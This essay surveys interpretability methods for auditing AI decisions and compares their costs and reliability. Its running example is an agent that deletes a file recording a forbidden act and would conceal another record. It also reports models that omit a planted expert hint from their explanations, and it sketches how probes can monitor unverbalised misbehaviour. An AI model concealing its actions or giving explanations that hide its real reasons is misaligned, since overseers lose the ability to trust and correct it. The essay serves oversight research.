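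During training, information may become readable in a model before the model uses it, as *Lagged Coupling* (2026) found. But a failed intervention doesn't prove that information is unused. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered the truth perfectly from a model that never answered truthfully in one type of trial. Weak steering along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials, though stronger steering might have.

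Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that a model tended to get wrong when it reasoned at length but right when Liu sampled new answers. A probe detected these failures with 71.6% accuracy, but 29 ways of steering the model failed to correct them. The direction that marked the failures overlapped by 85% to 88% with directions the model needed to answer the question. The signal may therefore have affected the decision, but in a form that this kind of steering couldn't change without also changing those directions.

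### What would falsify a self-explanation?

When a model explains an answer, it may draw on whatever produced the answer, or it may invent a plausible reason based on the answer. Eftekharizadeh set out what evidence would distinguish the two. The test questions began with a sentence stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made the three main models choose that option more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of their explanations, and the fourth in 6.4%.

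A model could use the expert's opinion to produce an explanation that doesn't mention the opinion. To test for this, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed and looked for signs of the opinion in the computation that produced the explanation. Each kind of evidence could also appear if the claim were false, so the proposed standard pairs it with a control that could disprove the claim.

| Evidence that the explanation uses the hint | Innocent alternative | Control |
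|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | These components matter for any text | Random components of the same kind |
| Copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes the explanation | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run with a different hint |
| A direction in the activations reveals the hint, and removing it changes the explanation | The method would find an influential direction anyway | A direction fitted in the same way after scrambling the labels |

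The second control showed that the effect of copying activations hardly depended on what the hint said. Activations copied from a run with the same hint moved the model's predictions by 0.194, and those copied from a run with a different hint moved them by 0.189.

For the third kind of evidence, Eftekharizadeh calculated how much of the effect the control reproduced:

share = |effect of the scrambled direction| ÷ |effect of the hint direction|

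To pass, the hint direction must have an effect distinguishable from zero, and the scrambled direction must reproduce less than half of that effect, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The scrambled direction's effect must also be small compared with the effect of changing the hint itself. These rules were fixed before the final test. In Llama-3.2-3B, the hint direction predicted differences between hints very accurately (R² of 0.95). It also had more effect than a random direction shaped like typical activations, which would have been reported as a success if that were the only control. But the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the hint direction's effect, so the hint direction failed the test.

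Another model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one of the measures, but the edits along its hint direction were about 3 and 12 times as large as those along the two control directions, which could explain the larger effect. Two directions of the same length can produce edits of very different sizes, because the size also depends on how much of the activation lies along each one. Researchers should therefore report the size of the edits they made.

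A failed test leaves open whether the explanation used the hint. In this study, even the largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the hint itself. The study tested the layer where the hint was easiest to read, which was layer 2 or 3 in the models with reported layers. These early layers are very close to the words of the hint, and the explanation may use the information only later, in another form.

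### How interventions mislead

A large edit can create an activation that the network would never produce on its own. The later layers may then respond to the damage, and the researcher may mistake this response for the effect of removing a belief. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends patching over ablation in most situations. Checking that the output still makes sense, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the odd numbers, detects only severe damage. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) requires an intervention to produce the specific answer the researchers predicted, since damage could easily change "Austin" to a wrong answer but is unlikely to change it to "Sacramento".

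Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained a model called Steerling-8B on text with missing tokens, so it learned a way to represent missing information. Researchers can therefore remove an input without creating a state that did not occur in training. Most models are not trained this way, so this does not help with them.

Other parts of a network can also make up for what a researcher removes. Munigety found features in GPT-2 small that responded strongly to particular names. Ablating them lowered the matching name's score by 0.7, compared with its usual lead of 3.73 over the wrong name. Yet with fifteen of them ablated together, the model still chose the right name 98% of the time. These fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so the rest could easily have held the same information. Likewise,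 an agent that still deletes a file after a researcher ablates a belief may have another copy of that belief. Munigety also found that the features most selective for a name tended to have less effect on the output, so a feature's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance.

Patching part of an activation can mislead a researcher even when patching all of it would not. Eftekharizadeh describes work by Makelov and colleagues on an illusion in which a patch changes the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 otherwise, but the later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every real applicant, but the later layers would respond if it changed. The clean activation is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (0, 0). If a researcher copies only the clean activation's component along the diagonal,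 where the two numbers are equal, into the corrupted activation, the result is (0.5, 0.5). The change in the second number may change the decision, which would lead the researcher to conclude wrongly that the model uses the missed payment. Patching the whole activation gives (1, 0) and has no effect on the decision, so comparing the two patches can reveal the mistake.

Patching compares two runs, so it misses whatever they share, such as Lucie's district. The choice of measure can also change the result. With only two possible answers, scores of 4.0, −1.0 and 2.5 correspond to refusal probabilities of 98%, 27% and 92%. Measured with probabilities, the effect of the same patch is 0.92 instead of 0.7, because probabilities change little once they are near 100%. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found a similar problem in tests of how GPT-2 XL recalls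 facts. When the researchers corrupted the prompt by substituting different words, their ratio for the importance of the subject's last token was 4.33 with probabilities and 1.22 with scores. When they used random noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

### Telling a belief from a goal

Even a clean intervention with a large effect may not show what kind of state the researcher changed. For example, the agent has a credence of 0.9 that a file records something forbidden, and it values removing the record at 1. If the effort of deleting the file counts for −0.3, deletion scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.6, while leaving the file alone scores 0. An intervention that lowers the credence to 0.2 reduces deletion's score to −0.1, and one that instead lowers the value of removing the record to 0.2 reduces it to −0.12. The agent leaves the file alone in both cases, so the researcher can't tell from this decision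 whether the intervention weakened a belief or a goal.

Directions in the activations can also mix different concepts. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that steering a model along a direction for a conclusion's plausibility can change whether the model judges the argument valid. Šekrst and Geld raise the same difficulty for tests of evaluation awareness. A state that represented only how artificial a prompt looks would respond to the steering and to the more realistic prompts just as a belief about being tested would. They also suggest that the edit in the odd-number experiment may have changed a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, instead of a belief.

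A belief should affect decisions that serve other goals, and a goal should lead to the same kind of outcome by other means. So the researcher can keep the intervention that stopped the deletion and put the agent in two new situations. In one, the agent has lost track of its work and would normally open the file to see what it has done. In the other, it finds a different record of the forbidden act and would normally rename that record to conceal it.

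| What the intervention weakened | Opens the file to check its past work? | Conceals the other record? |
|---|---|---|
| The belief that this file records its actions | No | Yes |
| The goal of hiding the act | Yes | No |
| A tendency to issue delete commands | Yes | Yes |

The researcher first has to confirm that the agent does both things without the intervention. Real results may also be less clear, because one edit can weaken both a belief and a goal.

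The same approach would help explain the odd numbers. After editing "reward" to "penalty", researchers could ask Claude to advise another model whose goal is to get the highest possible reward from the same line of code. Claude should recommend an odd number if the edit changed what it believes about the code, but should still recommend an even number if the edit only made it care less about reward.

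## How do reports and interventions compare in cost and reliability?

Telling a belief from a goal takes several interventions in several situations, so an investigator can't do it for every reason an agent might have had for deleting a file. A reader can suggest which reasons to test, but many of its suggestions will be wrong. The best way to combine readers and interventions depends on the resources needed to prepare and use each one, and on how much human work each requires.

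### Preparation

Asking the target model a question needs no preparation. Patching needs no training, but the researcher must be able to change activations while the model runs, which usually requires the weights. Training a probe takes very little computation, so most of the work is collecting labels.

Readers cost more because training one means training a language model. Karvonen and colleagues used 10 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train their oracle for Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. (A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.) For Llama-3.3-70B, they used 90 GPU-hours on H200s, a later chip. NLAs are more expensive because two models train together by reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues spent a day and a half on this stage for Gemma-3-27B, using two machines with eight H100s each:

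1.5 days × 24 hours × 16 chips = 576 GPU-hours

This stage of training raised the NLA's FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Excluding the warm start, training the NLA took about 21 GPU-hours per billion weights, compared with about 1.3 for each oracle. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the smaller oracle would cost $30 and this stage of the NLA about $1,700. A university lab could afford either, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that training an NLA for the largest models may take too much computing and time.

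An investigator who only wants to ask questions has little reason to train an NLA first. When the same researchers turned NLAs into oracles, they found that a simpler method based on predicting the preceding text often worked about as well and took less compute.

A developer can also use one reader for many investigations. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on the original model and applied it to altered versions without further training. NLAs also seemed to work on related versions of Claude, though the researchers did not study this carefully. Reuse has another advantage for oracles, since an oracle trained before a model learned a secret is less likely to miss that secret.

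### The price of one question

Suppose a target model has 32 layers and reads a 100-token prompt. To find which activations affect its decision, a researcher could patch every layer at every position, one at a time. That takes 32 × 100 = 3,200 runs for a single pair of prompts.

Attribution patching estimates all 3,200 effects with two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. The backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes.

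We can compare methods by counting the tokens each one runs through a model of the same size. The question and answer lengths below are assumptions.

| Method | Work involved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One oracle question about one activation | The target reads the prompt; the oracle reads 30 tokens and writes 20 | 150 |
| Asking the target model | It reads the prompt and a 20-token question, then writes 50 tokens | 170 |
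| One patch at one layer and position | Clean, corrupted and patched runs | 300 |
| Attribution patching everywhere | Two forward passes and one backward pass | About 400 |
| The deleted-file protocol's multiple-choice questions | 240 answers at 60 tokens each, plus two runs of the target | 14,600 |
| NLA descriptions at 50 positions | Up to 500 tokens written for each | Up to 25,000 |
| Patching everywhere | 3,200 runs | 320,000 |

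A single patch takes about as much compute as a question, so interventions need a lot of compute mainly when a researcher uses them to search for which activation to change. A single oracle answer also takes little compute, but the protocol repeats each question with different tokens, orders, wordings and controls because the answers are hard to trust otherwise. Those repeats multiply the compute by about a hundred.

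The table somewhat overstates the computation needed to patch everywhere. A patch can't affect earlier layers or earlier tokens, so software that reuses those results does only about a quarter of the work. The patched runs can also be done in parallel, whereas a reader generates its description one token at a time.

The gaps become much larger with longer transcripts. For a 10,000-token agent transcript, patching everywhere would take 320,000 runs of 10,000 tokens each, or 3.2 billion tokens. Attribution patching would take the equivalent of about 40,000 tokens. An NLA that described every token would write up to 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this level of coverage impractical for transcripts much longer than 10,000 tokens. They also rule out running NLAs on every token while a commercial model is in training, but think that probes and sparse autoencoders might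 need little enough compute.

### Human labour

Patching requires someone to write a contrasting prompt. This is easy for Lucie's application, because changing "missed payments: 1" to "missed payments: 0" alters one fact and keeps every token in the same position. An agent's transcript is harder to edit. If the investigator changes the deleted file from a log to a temporary file, the agent's earlier remarks about the file's contents no longer make sense. Changing those remarks too introduces more differences between the two runs, any of which could affect the decision.

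Suppose the investigator wants to test ten explanations with five pairs of prompts each, and each pair takes 20 minutes to write and check. Writing and checking all fifty pairs takes about 17 hours. Patching everywhere on all of them takes 160,000 runs, but for an 8-billion-weight model and 100-token prompts, one H100 could probably finish in less than an hour. For small models, then, preparing the prompts takes much longer than running the patches.

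Readers such as oracles and NLAs take less work per question than hand-tuned methods. The hand-tuned methods compared with Karvonen and colleagues' oracle on secret-keeping models took one to four steps. On the models trained to give bad advice, an alternative to the oracle needed about 100 sample outputs just to set its steering strength. But an oracle's user still has to find cases with known answers, and someone has to read what an NLA writes. At three quarters of a word per token, 25,000 tokens of descriptions is about 19,000 words, or around 80 minutes of reading. A language model can search and group the descriptions instead, but somebody should then check its work.

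AI agents could also write the contrasting prompts and run the patches. In the essay that defines introspection, Li argues that such automation often just has a program do the search instead of a person, and the program is still limited by the efficiency of its tools. For example, an agent that patches everywhere still needs 3,200 runs for each pair of prompts.

### What each method can discover and confirm

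| Method | What it can discover | What it can confirm | Typical error | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Anything the model can and will put into words | Little without another test | Omits the real reason or invents one | A planted hint changes the answer, but the explanation doesn't mention it |
| Probe | Only the answer to its one question | That the activations carry some information | Detects a property that merely accompanies the intended one | Accuracy falls on new subjects or negated sentences |
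| Activation oracle | Unexpected beliefs and goals, if the question is open | Little without controls | Answers from the nearby text, the question or its own knowledge | The answer stays the same without activations or with those from another run |
| NLA | Themes that nobody thought to ask about | Little without another test | Invents details or leaves out what matters | Details change from token to token or contradict the passage |
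| Attribution patching | Places in the network that may affect the decision | Nothing until someone patches them | Misjudges the effect of large differences | The actual patch has a different effect |
| Activation patching | Where a chosen difference between two prompts matters | That an activation affects the decision | Misses an effect because the network holds another copy of the information | Patching several places together has an effect that no single patch had |
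| Steering or ablation | Side effects on other behaviour | That changing a direction changes the decision | Damages the network or changes several concepts at once | Random directions have similar effects, or unrelated answers change too |

Interventions can show that an activation makes a difference, but somebody first has to choose what to change and what to call it.

Researchers use causal tracing, a form of patching, to find where a network stores a fact. For example, they corrupt the words "The Eiffel Tower" with random noise so that the model no longer completes "is in" with "Paris", then restore the original activations one at a time to see which ones bring "Paris" back. Chalmers complains that each search covers one fact that the researchers chose in advance, so it can't produce a list of what the model believes. Chalmers also finds that the method reveals little about goals. One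 reason may be that a goal learned in training has no phrase in the prompt to corrupt.

Errors in interventions are still much easier to correct than errors in reports. If a patch gives a surprising result, a researcher can repeat it in the other direction, on other prompts and with a random activation of the same size, and each test gives new evidence about what the network does. Repeatedly asking an oracle the same question is less useful because it mostly gives evidence about the oracle itself.

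### Models that predict the results of patching

The most direct comparison of reports with interventions is in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the result of a patching experiment without running it, and used the results of actual patching experiments as the correct answers.

The target model read a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers. The researchers recorded the model's activations on a matching prompt about Rome and copied them into the Paris run at one token, changing one of four blocks of layers at a time. For Qwen3-8B, they averaged the activations of nine layers and copied the average into all nine. They then checked whether the answer changed, for example from "France" to "Italy".

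A second model, the explainer, received the prompt, the token, the layers and the copied activation. It had to predict whether the patch would change the target's answer and what the answer would then be. Some explainers started as copies of the target and others as a different model. Only the explainer was trained. The table gives the share of cases in which the explainer got both predictions right.

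| Explainer | Qwen3-8B as target | Llama-3.1-8B as target |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target, trained | 64.0% | 48.6% |
| Copy of the target, trained without the activation | 59.9% | 45.2% |
| The other model, trained | 54.1% | 41.7% |
| Copy of the target, untrained | 5.0% | 3.2% |

Training made a large difference. Copies of the target beat outsiders by 9.9 and 6.9 percentage points, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. This meets the definition in Li's essay, because the explainers had the same kind of training and the same inputs. But the copies beat the outsiders even without the activation. Much of their advantage therefore probably comes from being able to predict how a similar model tends to answer, rather than from reading the activation.

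The trained Llama's score of 48.6% completely right is also close to what a simple program would get. The researchers balanced the data so that about half of the patches changed the answer. A program that always predicted "no change" and looked up the target's original answer would get about 50% completely right.

The explainers did much better than such a program at predicting *whether* the answer would change. They scored 80.2 for Qwen and 77.5 for Llama on macro F1, a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to changed and unchanged answers. Always predicting "no change" would score about 33. But a slightly more complex rule can match the Llama explainer. The researchers published how often Llama's answer changed for each block of layers and each type of token, such as the end of the city's name. A program that predicted whichever outcome was more common in the training data for that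 block and type of token would be right on 82% of the 5,600 test cases in those counts, and would score about 82 on macro F1. The counts may not cover every token in the test, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the explainer could have reached its score without using any information about the particular activation.

Li's essay warns that a model can often predict an experiment's result without any insight into itself, since anyone can guess that "Paris" matters more than "the" in a sentence about capitals. A better test would use pairs of cases with the same layers and type of token but different results.

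The researchers ran a similar test with hints. They added a line such as "Hint: The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and had explainers predict how the target's answer would change without it. Qwen3-8B's answer changed in two thirds of the test cases, but before training, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Models in other studies similarly left hints out of their explanations. After training on about 12,600 examples, a copy of Qwen got 83.4% of cases completely right, compared with 58.1% for a Llama explainer. This shows that training can make a model much better at recognizing that a hint mattered, at least for hints in a format it has practised on.

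For both tasks, though, running the experiment takes less compute than asking the explainer. A patched run only has to produce the target's next token, while the explainer has to process the same prompt plus a question and then generate a sentence. The experiment also gives the actual result, whereas the best patching explainer is wrong more than a third of the time.

Prediction makes more sense when each correct answer takes many runs to obtain. In another part of the study, explainers described the kinds of text that activate a given feature, which researchers normally work out from many passages. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, or 0.8% of the full set, a Llama explainer reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on Llama's own features. A Qwen explainer reached only 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were also lower than the Llama explainer's. Even the larger Llama-3.1-70B described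 the smaller Llama's features less well than the smaller Llama itself did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that a general-purpose reader will one day predict the results of patching and steering. Its predictions would be especially useful for experiments that nobody can run, but nobody could check those predictions directly. Li and colleagues write that models' descriptions of themselves "must always be validated against more rigorous techniques in high-stakes scenarios".

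### Using reports to choose what to test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using NLAs to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with other methods, even if those methods require more resources. They did this with the rigged calculator, where an attribution graph supported the NLA's account of how Claude reached its answer.

A rough calculation shows what this can save. Suppose there are 50 possible explanations for the deleted file, one of them is right, and each takes two hours to test. Testing them all takes 100 hours. Suppose instead that NLA descriptions point to five of them, with a 60% chance that the right one is included. The investigator tests those five in 10 hours and goes on to the other 45 only if all five fail. If the tests never reject the right explanation, the average time is at most

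10 + 0.4 × 90 = 46 hours

Running fewer tests also produces fewer false positives. If each wrong explanation has a 5% chance of passing, testing all 49 would produce about 2.5 false positives on average, while testing four would produce 0.2. A reader can therefore make the final conclusion more reliable even if the investigator doesn't count its claims as evidence.

The investigator may stop too early. When the right explanation isn't among the five, there is a 23% chance that at least one wrong explanation passes, so the investigator would stop with only wrong explanations in about 9% of all investigations. To reduce this risk, the investigator can include a few explanations that the reader didn't suggest, and can require a passing explanation to predict what the agent does in a new situation.

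The test should also depend as little as possible on the tool that reads the activations. When researchers edit an NLA's description and steer the model with the result, the NLA's reconstructor determines how the new words change the activations. Patching in activations from a contrasting prompt takes longer to prepare, but it doesn't rely on the NLA.

Some of the best tests don't change the activations. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes kept giving a wrong answer to a maths problem, such as 48 when its written calculations repeatedly gave 24. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already suspected that the model had memorized problems with incorrect answers, and used an NLA to investigate. The NLA's descriptions helped them trace the behaviour to the model's training data. Finding the faulty examples is more useful to a developer than a successful patch, because the developer can remove them.

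### Is prompting enough?

A sceptic could say that investigators should question the model instead of using the readers. Prompting tricks revealed hidden instructions far more often than an oracle did, and the best tool in the AuditBench study worked through ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably score well on all five tests they used to track their NLAs' progress. Those tests can show that one NLA is better than another, but not that an NLA is worth using when the text is available.

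Prompting also allows a simple causal test. An investigator can delete the line about Lucie's missed payment and run the lender's model again. If the model now approves the loan, the line affected the decision. This test needs only one more run and no access to the model's internals, so it makes sense to try it before patching.

But removing a line tests only the effect of its words. Suppose the agent mistook a configuration file for a temporary one, and no line in the transcript states the mistake. The investigator then has nothing to delete. They could add a line explaining what the file is, but this might change the agent's behaviour by making it more careful in general. Prompting is still a good place to begin, and for many ordinary decisions it may be all an investigator needs. It is weaker when the model's written reasoning leaves out most of the work, and a clean result is much less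 reassuring when the model may have a reason to hide its goal.

### Is full mechanistic analysis better?

The opposite objection is that both reports and isolated patches are shortcuts, and that researchers should work out how the network computes its decisions. Until recently, most people thought this would first require separating the network into parts that each respond to one thing, because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

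Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers misread this evidence. In the image model that shaped much of the early work, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Later design improvements made 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data. Cammarata thinks researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights, so they could study networks directly and have AI agents run many experiments to test their explanations.

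If this is right, researchers wouldn't need to train a second network to untangle the first, and they would depend less on what a reader's description happens to include. Mechanistic analysis can also show how representations combine across layers, which an NLA can't do because it describes one activation at a time. But Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and a clear description of every neuron still wouldn't be a list of beliefs and goals. Someone would have to show that thousands of neurons together represent "this file records what I did", and that the agent deleted the file because of that representation. Li sees the same trade-off across the field, with full reverse-engineering being faithful to the network but painstaking, and trained explainers being easier to scale but less faithful.

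Two leading teams have moved away from full reverse-engineering as their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team turned towards problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well. A year later, Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had mainly pursued a complete understanding of how networks work and now gives more weight to research likely to help safety within about 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words, finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on how models think and generalize. Both teams based these decisions on what they expect to be useful soon, so the decisions are only weak evidence about whether full reverse-engineering will eventually succeed.

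Monitoring and investigation call for different methods because the methods differ so much in how much computation they require. Suppose a developer wants to check a million transcripts of 10,000 tokens each. An NLA would write up to 5 trillion tokens to describe every token in them. A probe needs only about 4,000 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 8 billion to run even a small target model, so the developer can use it on every transcript. If the probe flags one transcript in a thousand, NLA descriptions at 50 positions in each flagged transcript would take up to 25 million tokens. Investigators could then use contrasting prompts and patches only on the few cases that still look serious.

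This arrangement would miss any misbehaviour that the probe wasn't trained to detect, so the developer should also run the NLA on some transcripts that the probe did not flag. A random sample of 1,000 would use up to another 25 million tokens. If a problem affected one transcript in 500, the sample would have an 86% chance of including at least one example, though the NLA's output might still omit it.
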